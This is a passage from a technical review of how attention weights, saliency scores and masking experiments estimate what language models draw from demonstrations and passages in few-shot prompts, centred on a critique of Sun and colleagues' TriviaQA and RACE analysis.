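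That conclusion is hard to accept, because filler lowers the mean attention score of any long passage, and a model that uses the museum passage efficiently should concentrate its attention on "after a flood". TriviaQA cannot completely rule the conclusion out, however, since models can answer many of its questions from training alone.

There is some evidence that certain attention heads favor the sentences that support the right answer. *AttnComp* (2025), a method for shortening retrieved text, scores each head by how much attention it gives those sentences. Certain heads in the middle layers score noticeably higher in Mistral-7B-v0.2, a Llama model and a Qwen model. Averaging over all heads and all passage tokens would hide most of this difference. For the same reason, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), which measures attention to documents placed before a question, reports the highest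 total attention that any one head in each layer gives the documents.

The comparison also contains the best evidence *for* Sun and colleagues' view. The query passage scores 5 times as high as a demonstration passage in the last layer, 16 times as high at half depth and 7 times as high at quarter depth. The two kinds of passage are about equally long, so length cannot explain the difference. If attention were spread evenly over the prompt, each token would score between 4 and 5. In the last layer, the query passage gets about that even share, and a demonstration passage gets about a fifth of it.

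Attention from the first generated token clearly differs between the demonstrations and the query passage. But it would also differ in a model that had learned everything it could from the demonstrations, because only the query passage contains the answer to the current question. The query passage is also closer to the end of the prompt, which alone may raise its attention score.

### Real and random passages

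On TriviaQA, the scores change little when random text replaces the real passages. In the last layer, the demonstration passage's score falls from 0.81 to 0.69 and the query question's rises from 59.09 to 60.72. The largest relative changes are at quarter depth, where the query question's score rises from 68.31 to 90.06 and the demonstration answer's falls from 0.91 to 0.61.

Scores per token are comparable only between prompts of similar length. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) proves that softmax weights shrink roughly in proportion to 1/length as a prompt grows, unless the vectors are large enough to counteract this. The lengths here are close, at about 1,680 for the real passages and 1,530 for the random ones. But the prompt with real passages had two demonstrations, while the one with random text had about seven on average.

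The similarity suggests that attention from the first generated token depends mainly on the position and role of each component rather than on the content of the passages. This fits Sun and colleagues' view. Real and random passages may still affect the output differently, because attention weights do not measure what the attended tokens contribute to it.

*The Structural Attention Tax* reports that adding facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) to the prompt reduced the demonstrations' share of attention in Mistral-7B from about 23% to about 13%. The added facts corrected some of the model's answers and made others wrong, but attention patterns were similar in both groups. Two prompts can therefore have nearly the same component scores even when the added text helps in one and harms in the other.

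The RACE results fit less well with the idea that the content of the passages matters little. Sun and colleagues describe the distributions with real and random passages as "highly similar", but the demonstration distractors, which are the examples the model should imitate, receive much less attention from the first generated token when the passages are random. Their score in the last layer falls from 8.81 to 2.29. The passages score higher in all four layers when they are random, partly because the random text is shorter. When the scores are multiplied by length, the totals differ by less than 10% in three of the layers, but in the last layer the random passages still receive about a third more attention.

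Attention within the demonstrations changes too. In the deeper layers, all the links between a passage and the other parts of its demonstration are much weaker when the passage is random. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because random text is less related in meaning to the question, answer and distractors. This explanation is sensible but conflicts with their conclusion. If a model could not relate a passage to its question and answer, we would not expect it to link them more strongly when the passage is real.

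The difference shows that the passage's content affects attention inside the demonstration, even where the first generated token's average attention to the passage barely reflects it. It does not show that the model learned how to write distractors from a passage, because the difference might come from something simple, such as a name that appears in both the question and the passage.

The two tasks seem to involve different models, which could partly explain the contrast between their results. The RACE plot of these links covers 40 layers, which fits a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model but not Mistral, which has 32. The TriviaQA plot fits Mistral.

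Length also distorts the comparison of the three RACE links. The average covers about 400 words when the distractors attend to the passage, but perhaps a dozen when the passage attends to the question. The distractors' link to the passage would therefore have a low mean even if a large share of their attention went to the passage. The TriviaQA comparison does not have this problem, because the question and the answer attend to the same passage. The answer's lower score in TriviaQA might mean that it gets information about the passage through the question, which has already attended to the passage.

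### Later measurements of attention by component

Many later papers draw conclusions from the same kind of measurement, sometimes with much weaker evidence. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) shows the attention of one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B on one randomly chosen maths problem. That head gives little attention to the worked examples, and the paper concludes that the model "largely ignores exemplars". A model of this size has hundreds of heads, so one head is weak evidence of how the others behave.

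In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an existing set of tests with a made-up notation. For example, an asterisk means "give the opposites" and a hash sign means "swap the words", so "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor". Their prompts mixed examples of each single skill with examples of both skills combined. In three middle layers of Mistral-7B, the query gave somewhat more attention on average to the combined examples than to the single-skill examples, but the amounts were of roughly the same order of magnitude.

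Raising the number of single-skill examples from 2 to 30 per skill lowered Llama-13B's average accuracy on combined queries by 7.5%. More examples of one skill also made models more likely to perform only that skill. The examples the model attended to evidently influenced its answers for the worse.

Liu and colleagues note that a model could give each group similar attention and still make clever use of each in a different way, but they consider this unlikely because of their other experiments. One of these compared the outputs of the attention step for single-skill and combined queries. On a combination that models handled badly, the outputs were about as similar between the two kinds of query as within each kind, while on one they handled well, the outputs for the two kinds differed clearly. Sun and colleagues have no such comparison case, so it is unclear how their scores would look if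 a model did learn from demonstration passages.

The experiment closest in design to theirs used images. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) asked seven models to caption a picture after showing them other pictures with captions as demonstrations. When they replaced the demonstration pictures with black ones, most models captioned about as well as before, and the distribution of total attention over the prompt did not change substantially. When they removed the pictures altogether, two of the models did much worse, especially with few demonstrations. The long-context Llama's performance on TriviaQA dropped similarly without passages.

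High attention to part of a prompt does not necessarily mean that part helps the model. In its middle and final layers, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, one of those two models, concentrated on the pictures and ignored the captions. Yet it did better on two of the three captioning benchmarks when the demonstration pictures were black. In another model, Idefics2, attention and performance changed together. After training to follow instructions, it seemed to ignore the middle of the prompt beyond the first layer, and dos Santos and colleagues found that it also gained less from demonstrations than before.

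Attention to context often rises when researchers train a model to rely on it. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) trains models on answers preceded by relevant text. When generating each word piece, models with ordinary training more often gave the most attention to their own answer so far, while the newly trained models more often gave it to the supplied text. This training raised average scores on 11 question-answering datasets by 5.5 points. Without the supplied text, the newly trained models did no better than the ordinary ones and sometimes worse, so they had come to depend on that text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* also found that Qwen3 models gave more attention to the context after training with relevant documents.

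*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) compares two models given exactly the same tokens, so length can't explain the difference in their attention. The prompt contained one instruction to follow and several distracting ones. In layer 31, a 3-billion-parameter Granite model trained to tie each instruction to its own data gave 23.4% of its attention to the right instruction and 5.6% to the distracting one that received the most. The standard version gave 14.5% to the right instruction and 47.5% to a distracting one. This is a single example, and training changes more than attention, so the change in attention may be a side effect of the model's improvement rather than its cause.

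Two studies more directly compare the attention each part of a prompt receives with what the model relies on. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, models need the random walks in the prompt to answer. The walks received more attention relative to the instructions with 16 demonstrations than with none, mainly in the middle and later layers. Weighting attention by the size of what each token contributes gave the same result.

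*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) found no such relation in models that control robots. The researchers tested 24 instructions in two versions of a model. For each instruction, they measured how much attention went to the words that set it apart from the alternative, and how often the robot followed it. The rank correlation was −0.010, with a 95% interval from −0.250 to 0.212. A weak relation is still possible, but it would be too weak to predict from attention whether the robot will obey.

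The result can also depend on which layer a researcher examines. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studies a model whose prompt contains "virtual tokens", which are vectors trained for a task. Their share of attention peaks at 25.2% in layer 7 and falls to 2.1% in the last layer. Blocking access to them reduced accuracy to the level without any task-specific context, so they matter more than the last-layer figure alone would suggest. The study also plots attention along a written instruction of about 1,850 tokens. Most of the attention falls on the opening task statement and the closing format rule, with little on the long list of criteria in between. The paper calls these plots "descriptive" and relies on blocking to test what the model uses.

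## Estimating the information that flows from passages to answers

Sun and colleagues also estimated information flow, the influence of one token's representation on another's, to confirm what their attention scores suggested. They used saliency scores, which multiply each attention weight by its effect on the model's loss. Little information seemed to pass from a demonstration passage to its answer by this measure, too. A saliency score comes closer to measuring influence than an attention weight does, but it is still an estimate, and averaging it over tokens again tends to lower the scores of long passages.

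### From one attention link to a score

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose that in one head, position $i$ gives position $j$ the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \alpha_{ij}$ is the rate at which the loss changes as this weight grows and all the other weights stay fixed. Removing the link is a step of $-\alpha_{ij}$, so to first order the loss changes by

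$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha_{ij}=0) - \mathcal{L} \approx -\,\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

If the weight is 0.2 and the gradient is −1.5, removing the link should raise the loss by 0.3, which would cut the probability of the right answer by about a quarter. If the gradient is positive, removing it should improve the prediction.

The gradient brings in two things that the weight leaves out. A head's output $y_i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the gradient is

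$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = v_j \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}$$

The first factor is the content that token $j$ supplies, and the second is how much the loss depends, through all the later layers, on the head's output at position $i$. A token with a large attention weight but a tiny value vector therefore gets a low score.

A layer has many heads, and the usual formula adds up their products before taking the absolute value:

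$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\,\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha^{(l,h)}_{ij}}\,\right|$$

Summing the products across heads before taking the absolute value lets heads cancel. If the product is −0.30 in one head and +0.28 in another, the score is 0.02, as if almost nothing passed between the two tokens, although both heads affect the prediction. Taking the absolute value in each head first would give 0.58. Summing first gives a reasonable estimate of what would happen if the link disappeared from every head at once, but it is less suitable for claiming that no information moved.

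To get a score for two components, researchers average over all pairs of tokens that connect them:

$$S_{X \to Y} = \frac{1}{|X|\,|Y|} \sum_{i \in Y} \sum_{j \in X} I_l(i,j)$$

Here the absolute value comes before averaging, so opposite effects of different tokens cannot cancel. If half the tokens in a passage help the prediction slightly and the other half harm it equally, the passage gets a positive score, even though removing all of them would have no effect to first order. To estimate the effect of the whole passage, the researchers could add up the signed products over all its tokens and take the absolute value last, using only the gradients they have already computed.

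### Label words as anchors

Sun and colleagues' method comes most directly from *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), in which Wang, Li and colleagues studied classification. Each demonstration was a short text followed by a label, such as a film review followed by "Positive". Their main model was GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They tested it on film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue, with one demonstration per class.

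Wang and colleagues computed three averages for each layer: the flow from the text to the label words that follow it, the flow from the label words to the final position (where the model makes its prediction), and, as a baseline, the flow between all other pairs of tokens. In early layers, text-to-label flow was high and label-to-prediction flow was low. In deep layers, label-to-prediction flow dominated. They proposed that label words act as "anchors" that gather information from the demonstrations in early layers, and that the model reads this information from them in later layers.

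Part of this shift follows from the architecture. If the loss depends only on the prediction at the final position, text-to-label flow in the last layer must be zero, because a change at a label word in that layer can no longer reach the final position. A change in the layers just below has only a few remaining layers through which to reach it. The decline of text-to-label flow with depth is therefore weak evidence by itself for the anchor hypothesis.

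An experiment in which Wang and colleagues blocked attention gives the hypothesis better support. In GPT2-XL and the larger GPT-J, they set the attention from label words to all earlier words to zero in five layers at a time. They measured how often the model still gave the same label and how many of its five most likely next words stayed the same. Blocking the first five layers changed the output most, while blocking the last five had little effect. This contrast between early and late layers has the same architectural explanation as before, but the researchers also blocked attention from random words that were not labels. Doing so in the first five layers had little effect, so the output evidently depends on what the label words in particular gather there.

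For the later layers, they tested whether attention to a label word predicts the label that the model will choose. They measured this with AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the model picks a label has more attention on that label than a randomly chosen case in which it does not. In deep layers it approached 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. This is a correlation with the label the model chose, whether or not that label was correct. The test has no obvious counterpart for demonstration passages, because a label word is itself a possible answer to the query, so attention to it can favor that answer, whereas a passage about ferries offers no candidate answer to a question about a museum.

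They also kept only the internal vectors of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:", and discarded the rest of the demonstrations. GPT-J then gave the same label as with the full prompt in 89% of cases, and its accuracy was 55.6%, compared with 56.8% for the full prompt. With only the *text* of those words, agreement was 53%, so the vectors must contain information from the rest of the demonstrations. The label words don't hold all of that information, because when the researchers kept the vectors of other words instead, the best of 20 random selections still gave 71% agreement.

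Wang and colleagues list their restriction to classification as a limitation. Extending the method to answers drawn from long passages meant working with much more text. The demonstrations in one of their prompts total between 18 and 151 tokens on average, depending on the task, while a single TriviaQA passage in Sun and colleagues' prompts is about 528 tokens long.

### The flow out of demonstration passages

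Sun and colleagues computed saliency scores in Mistral for prompts with one demonstration and its full passage, and for prompts with two demonstrations whose passages were random text of half the length. On TriviaQA, the flow from the passage to the answer was far lower than the flow from the question to the answer in every layer, and about equal to the flow from the passage to the question. They conclude that information flows mainly from the question to the answer, "independent of the passage".

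On RACE, flow from the passage to the distractors was higher than flow from the passage to the answer on TriviaQA, but well below flow from the correct answer to the distractors. The main source is the question according to the body of the paper, but the answer according to the appendix.

Both tasks showed similar patterns with random passages. Random text gives a baseline because it contains nothing that bears on the answer. If a real passage passes on information that random text lacks, its flow should be higher. But the two prompts also differ in the number of demonstrations and the length of the passages, and the paper plots the curves without giving numbers, so it is hard to tell how far the flow from real passages exceeds the baseline.

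Averaging is a larger problem, as it was for the attention scores. A TriviaQA passage is more than 24 times as long as its question, so the question would contribute more in total only if its score per pair of tokens were more than 24 times the passage's. Sun and colleagues call the passage's score "significantly lower" but don't give the ratio. Totals can also mislead, because they add up hundreds of small absolute values that might cancel if they kept their signs. Neither the mean nor the total estimates what would happen if the answer's tokens could not attend to the passage at all.

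The phrase "independent of the passage" also assumes that the information flowing from the question to the answer originated in the question. On TriviaQA, some of it may have come from the passage through the question's tokens. If the demonstration question is "When does the ferry leave?", its tokens may already contain "nine" by the time the answer attends to them. The saliency score would count this as flow from question to answer, because it measures the effect of a link, not where the information originated. The measured flow from passage to question shows that information does take the first step of this route, and the flow is about as strong per pair as the direct flow from passage to answer.

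RACE is a cleaner test in this respect because the question and the correct answer come before the passage. Information from the passage therefore has to reach the distractors directly or through the few formatting tokens and earlier distractors in between. This may be why the direct flow from the passage was higher on this task, though scores from different tasks are not strictly comparable, and RACE passages are also shorter, which raises the mean. A RACE passage is still at least ten times as long as the correct answer, so the same length problem affects the comparison with answer-to-distractor flow.

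### What the same score shows for a passage the model must read

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a case where a model certainly does use a passage, which makes it useful for checking how the score behaves. Its benchmark gives a model a text of about 229 tokens and five-option multiple-choice questions about causes. Some questions ask for a cause or effect stated in the text. Others ask what a new action would lead to, or what would have happened if the past had been different. The researchers removed causes and effects that strong models could link without reading the text.

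For 500 examples, they marked the evidence in the text needed for the answer and computed mean saliency scores in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They took the absolute value of the scores in each head before adding them, so scores from different heads could not cancel out. The table gives averages over layers. Each column adds up to 1, so the scores are evidently relative sizes.

| Flow | Stated cause or effect | New action | Altered past |
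|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to chosen option | 0.142 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| Other text to chosen option | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| Question to chosen option | 0.231 | 0.243 | 0.234 |
| Chosen option to final position | 0.503 | 0.542 | 0.540 |
| All other pairs | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.039 |

Even on questions about stated causes and effects, the evidence scored well below the question. Yet when Li and colleagues blocked attention from the options to the evidence in layers 1 to 24, accuracy on these questions fell from 0.827 to 0.579. Blocking it in the remaining layers did not change accuracy. A passage can therefore strongly affect accuracy and still score lower per token than the question. Sun and colleagues averaged over the whole passage instead of the evidence alone, which lowers the score further.

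On the other two kinds of question, blocking the evidence in the early layers barely changed accuracy, which Li and colleagues interpret as a failure to use the context. Yet the evidence's score was only about a third lower than for stated causes and effects (0.097 compared with 0.142), where blocking it lowered accuracy by 25 points. The size of a score therefore tracks the effect of removing a link only loosely.

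Accuracy of 0.579 is also far above the 0.2 expected from guessing among five options. Some wrong options may be easy to rule out without the evidence. Information about the evidence may also reach the options through other tokens, such as those in the question, because the researchers blocked only the direct links.

### How far to trust a first-order estimate

The derivation assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight goes to zero, which need not be true. Suppose the loss is $e^{-10s}$, where $s$ is the total weight that a head gives to some piece of evidence, and that $s$ is 0.6. The loss is then about 0.0025, and the weight times its gradient is about −0.015, so the estimated rise in the loss is 0.015. But setting $s$ to 0 would raise the loss to 1, an increase about 67 times as large. The estimate is too low because the model is already confident, so the curve is nearly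 flat where the gradient is measured.

Redundancy has a similar effect. If two heads bring the same fact to the same position and either would be enough, removing one changes little, and both can get low scores. Only removing both would show that the model depends on the fact. A low saliency score is therefore weaker evidence than a blocking experiment with no effect. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran blocking experiments, but Sun and colleagues did not in this part of their study.

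That gap matters less for the overall result than for the explanation. Replacing the passages with random text was already an intervention, and it did no visible harm on TriviaQA. Saliency scores could have helped explain how the passages fail to help, for instance by showing that their content never reaches the answers. Averages are not enough to show this when they dilute long passages and leave out information that reaches the answers through the question.

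The part of the output that the loss covers also matters. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations that contain worked reasoning. It argues that a score computed only at the final answer can miss their influence, because the demonstrations may shape the steps that the model writes, and those steps then determine the answer. Yan and colleagues therefore computed saliency at every output step. In one maths problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct used an irrelevant number, 160, from a demonstration about jars of coins. The saliency map for that step showed a strong link from the demonstration's "160" to the output.

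They inspected 180 wrong answers and estimated that demonstrations had distracted the model in about 60% of them, although only 17 visibly included information from a demonstration. The estimate is rough because it depends on reading saliency maps by hand. The argument about timing probably matters little for TriviaQA, where answers are a few words long. It could matter more for RACE, where the model writes three distractors and the passage might influence a word in the middle of one.

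### Maps of the flow within demonstrations

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trace how information moves through demonstrations from layer to layer. Their inputs are letters, words or single sentences, so they are better evidence of the routes information can take through a model than of what happens with long passages.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, used the same saliency formula on tasks such as giving the next letter of the alphabet, mainly with DeepSeek-Coder-7B. In layers 1 to 14, most of the flow stayed within the demonstrations. In layers 15 and 16 it shifted towards the final token, and in later layers the flow from the query to the final token stood out. The architecture again partly causes the decline in flow within the demonstrations.

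However, they also have evidence that does not depend on saliency. They took the vector at the final position from a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it into a prompt that had only a query. The model could then perform the task, and did so best when the vector came from a middle layer, where information about the task had accumulated but the model had not yet turned it into a specific answer. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* found a similar division when one demonstration followed the wrong rule. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors could detect both the right rule and the wrong one in early to middle layers, but the model's preference for either emerged only in late layers.

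*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed map of this flow. They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant events and "bar" after unpleasant ones. They built pairs of prompts that differed in one sentence or label and copied internal vectors from one prompt to the other, rather than estimating effects from gradients. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. In the upper layers, about ninety heads compare the class of the query with these stored classes and copy the matching label.

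Replacing one of six demonstration sentences with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping its label, cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18. Most of this effect came through the label tokens' key vectors, which determine how much attention those tokens receive. A demonstration sentence can therefore strongly affect the answer without the final position attending to it, by changing how much attention a later token receives. A component attention score for the sentence would not capture this effect, but saliency scores for the links from sentence to label can, because the gradient runs through the later layers.

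Replacing a sentence with another of the same class barely changed the answer, so only the sentence's class mattered. None of the twenty writing heads accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and disabling six of them had no more effect than disabling six random heads from the same layers. Methods that look for one strong link are poorly suited to an effect spread across so many heads.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) asked which routes are *sufficient* for a task. They tested Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They kept only the links from each demonstration's input to its output, from those outputs to the final position, and from the query to the final position. On all other links, they replaced the vectors with ones from a prompt of random words. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less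 than 60% on the other two, including capitals.

The missing accuracy came largely from links between demonstrations, which ran from one input to the next or from one output to the next, mostly in the lower half of the network. Restoring these links brought the model to at least 90% of its full accuracy on every task with ten demonstrations. Sun and colleagues measured flow only within each demonstration, so their scores would not include any influence a passage has on the answer through a later demonstration.

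Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the links carry. On the capitals task, performance collapsed when the vectors passed from outputs to the final position contained wrong pairs, such as France and London, so those vectors must convey the relation between input and output. On a task that matched athletes to their sports, wrong pairs hardly affected performance as long as each still consisted of an athlete and a sport. How much of the relation a model extracts from its demonstrations therefore depends on the task. TriviaQA may be closer to the athletes task, since the model may only need to know that a short factual answer should follow.

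Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, offer some support for treating contributions as additive, as a first-order estimate does. They let the final position attend to one demonstration at a time and recorded the vector that certain heads produced to represent the task. A weighted sum of these vectors came close to the full prompt's vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). But the best-fitting weights shifted, often substantially, depending on whether the demonstrations could attend to one another. When some demonstrations were ambiguous, this interaction led these heads to attend more to the clear ones. A demonstration's contribution therefore depends on which others are in the prompt, so a saliency score measured with one demonstration may not hold with four.

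## Masking tokens to see what the prediction depends on

A saliency score estimates how the loss would change if an attention link were removed. Masking experiments remove the link and measure the change, usually as lost accuracy. In classification tasks, models lose little accuracy when the query cannot attend to the words of the demonstrations, but much more when those words are missing from the prompt. Text can therefore affect the prediction even if the answer position hardly needs to attend to it directly, because other tokens carry information from it.

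### What a mask does to a head

To mask a link, researchers set its scaled dot product to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The remaining weights must still sum to 1. If $B$ is the set of tokens that position $i$ can no longer read, every other token $j$ gets the weight

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{n \in B} \alpha_{in}}$$

In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first token raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The head's output loses the first token's content, but it also includes more of the other two tokens' content. This side effect is small if the masked tokens had little weight. Masking tokens that had 0.13 of a head's attention raises the other weights by 15%, while masking tokens that had 0.9 makes the other weights ten times as large, and the head's output may then be unlike anything the later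 layers received in training.

Researchers also have to choose which positions to block from attending to the masked tokens. For the passage about the ferry to Skarn, they could block only the final position, the whole query, or every token after the passage, including the demonstration's own question and answer. Only the last option keeps all information in the passage from reaching later tokens.

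### Content words, stopwords and templates

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) blocked the whole query in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They are a different team from the one that made LongBench. They used six classification datasets, with four demonstrations per prompt and up to 500 test items per dataset. In the news task, each demonstration has "Article:" followed by a short news text, then "Answer:" followed by a topic such as "Sports".

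They divided the tokens of each demonstration into three types. Template tokens are the fixed parts, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the line breaks. Stopword tokens are punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "of" that also occur in the task instruction. Content tokens are the other words of the news text. With the Llama tokenizer, a prompt averages about 221 content tokens, 45 stopword tokens and 53 template tokens.

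The model first processed the demonstrations normally, so their tokens could attend to one another. The researchers then hid one or two types of token from the query. The instruction and the labels, such as "Sports", stayed visible. The table gives average accuracy over the six datasets.

| What the query could read, besides instruction and labels | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
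| Everything | 70.7 | 73.6 | 80.2 |
| Everything except content | 66.9 | 72.3 | 79.6 |
| Everything except stopwords | 68.2 | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Everything except template | 37.9 | 40.1 | 57.4 |
| Only content | 37.9 | 39.2 | 49.5 |
| Only stopwords | 59.4 | 62.9 | 77.9 |
| Only template | 67.3 | 71.4 | 79.2 |
| (No demonstrations in the prompt) | 36.0 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

Masking the content lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 3.8 points and Mistral's by 0.6, while masking the template lowered them by 32.8 and 22.8. The predictions therefore depended least on the words that a human reader would learn from.

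Mistral's accuracy fell only slightly on average, but it changed more on individual datasets. Masking the content raised accuracy from 73.6 to 78.9 on RTE and lowered it from 78.6 to 72.9 on CB, although both datasets test whether a model can tell if one text follows from another. CB has only 250 test items, so some of this variation is probably noise.

The number of tokens does not explain the difference between types. In the longer version of the paper, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) let the query read the same number of tokens of each type, chosen at random. Mistral scored 58.0 with 10 content tokens, 70.8 with 10 stopword tokens and 76.3 with 10 template tokens. With 40 template tokens it scored 80.2, the same as with the full prompt, but with 40 content tokens it scored only 63.0.

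Masking one type of token may barely lower the score even when those tokens hold useful information, because other tokens can hold the same information. Masking the stopwords lowered Mistral's score by 0.8 points. With only the stopwords, instruction and labels visible, Mistral still scored 77.9. The stopwords and the template evidently each hold much of the information needed for the prediction, so masking either one lowers the score little if the other remains visible.

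### Line breaks account for much of the loss

The template's lead over the content depends heavily on how the experiment treated line breaks. Line breaks belong to both the template and the stopwords, and the researchers hid them whenever they hid either type. When they left the line breaks visible and hid only the rest of the template, the loss shrank from 32.8 to 7.7 points in Llama 2 7B, from 33.5 to 2.4 in Llama 2 13B, and from 22.8 to 3.8 in Mistral.

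Masking the template still reduced performance more than masking the content, but for Llama 2 7B the ratio between the two losses fell from about nine to about two. When the line breaks were visible, masking the stopwords reduced performance by at most 1 point in any of the seven models. A line break comes right after a text or a label and can attend to everything before it, even though it looks like the least informative token in the prompt.

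Masking the template should leave both content and stopwords visible, but on four of the six datasets, Llama 2 7B's main scores for this condition match its content-only scores to the decimal. The same happens with Llama 2 13B. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each score is an average over several sets of demonstrations. If the averages are correct, they would also mean that adding content to the stopwords lowers Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 59.4 to 37.9. The runs may have hidden the stopwords too, in which case the 32.8-point drop comes from losing the template, stopwords and line breaks together.

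The template also mattered more than the content when the line breaks were visible and in the tests with equal numbers of tokens. The same seems true of a newer model, Gemma 3 4B, released in 2025. It averaged 81.4 on three of the datasets with the template masked and 85.6 with the content masked, though the paper gives no score for the unmasked prompt.

### Deleting the content instead of hiding it

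When the content is masked from the query, information from it can still reach the query through the template tokens, which have already attended to the content. To prevent this, Bai and colleagues deleted tokens from the prompt, so that no other token could absorb information from them. They ran this experiment on four models from 2023 and again averaged the results over the six datasets.

| Prompt | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
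|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
| Content masked from the query | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| Content deleted | 44.3 | 54.9 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| Stopwords deleted | 58.3 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 80.9 |
| Template deleted from the demonstrations | 17.4 | 29.0 | 36.9 | 63.0 |

Masking the content from the query lowered Llama 7B's score by 2 points, while deleting it lowered the score by about 20. Deleting lowered scores more than masking in all four models, by 5.5 to 17.9 points. Bai and colleagues conclude that the content helps indirectly, because the template and stopword tokens take in information from it and pass it on to the query.

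Llama 13B shows the smallest gap, which probably understates the effect. Deleting the content raised this model's accuracy from 39.9 to 54.5 on CB, where it does badly even with an intact prompt. On the other dataset that tests whether one text follows from another, deleting the content lowered accuracy from 70.6 to 55.1.

Deletion also has a weakness, because it changes what a demonstration looks like. Only a few commas and a stray "the" remain of the news text, followed by "Answer: Business". In the replacement experiments described earlier, leaving out demonstration inputs harmed performance much more than replacing them with unrelated text. Some of the 18-point gap between masking and deleting in Llama 7B may therefore come from the nearly empty slot, not from the loss of those particular words. To separate the two effects, researchers could replace the content with unrelated words of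 the same length and then mask it from the query. If accuracy stayed near 72.8, the usefulness of the template tokens would not depend on the meaning of the original words.

Deleting the template from both the demonstrations and the query reduced accuracy to 0% for every model and task. This reveals little about the demonstrations, because without "Answer:" at the end of the query the model has no cue to produce a label. Restoring the prompt's last token returned accuracy to its original level. The table's last row is more informative because the query kept its template.

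### How unread text can still matter

The indirect route has the same two steps as the route from a passage through its question, described earlier. If a demonstration contains a news text about baseball, followed by "Answer:" and "Sports", information from the text can move to the tokens of "Answer:" in an early layer, and from those tokens to the query in a later layer.

Suppose the final position gives the news text a weight of 0.01 and the tokens of "Answer:" a weight of 0.3, and those tokens gave 0.6 of their attention to the text in an earlier layer. Multiplying the weights along the route through "Answer:" gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which is 18 times the direct weight. This product is only a rough measure of the text's influence, because it ignores what the tokens contribute and how each layer transforms it.

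A template token can absorb information only from text that comes before it. "Answer:" follows the news text, while "Article:" precedes it and can hold information only about earlier demonstrations. If the indirect explanation is right, "Answer:" should matter more. The longer version of the paper tests this by letting the query attend only to the instruction, the labels and the template. From that starting point, hiding words like "Article" lowered Llama 33B's average score over the six datasets by 1.2 points, and hiding words like "Answer" lowered it by 6.4. This fits the explanation, but the query also ends with "Answer:", so the model may simply use the earlier copies to find where a label belongs.

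The template words matter for their meaning as well as for the content they absorb. When Bai and colleagues replaced them with random strings such as "dsafjkldafdsajk", repeated in every demonstration, Llama 7B's average fell from 74.8 to 15.5 and Llama 33B's from 81.6 to 68.2, even though the strings could still absorb content from the news texts. The larger drop in Llama 7B suggests that the smaller model depends more on the words' meaning.

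Repetition also had a large effect. Mistral averaged 55.4 on three datasets when every text followed "dog:" and every label followed "cat:", but 15.3 when each demonstration had its own pair of words, such as "juice:" and "wine:". In the second case, the query also ended with a word that had not come before any label in the prompt, so the pattern did not show that a label should come next. The template therefore helps partly by providing a recognisable layout.

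Information from the demonstration texts could also have reached the prediction through the labels, which the main experiments never hid. The label-word study described earlier found that words such as "Positive" gather information from the text before them. Bai and colleagues tested the labels' role by hiding them along with the content and stopwords. Llama 7B's accuracy on DBPedia, which has 14 classes, fell from 66.2 to 0.2. On a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, it fell only from 58.4 to 55.3. The experiments thus support the idea that information from the demonstration texts reaches the prediction indirectly, but they don't establish how much passes through the template and how much through the labels.

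### Question answering without passages

The question-answering tests are closer to Sun and colleagues' task, but still quite different from it. Bai and colleagues asked seven models everyday questions from CommonsenseQA and had them write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Each prompt again had four demonstrations. These are the scores for three of the models.

| What the query could read, besides instruction and answers | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
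|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except content | 25.89 | 24.71 | 25.47 |
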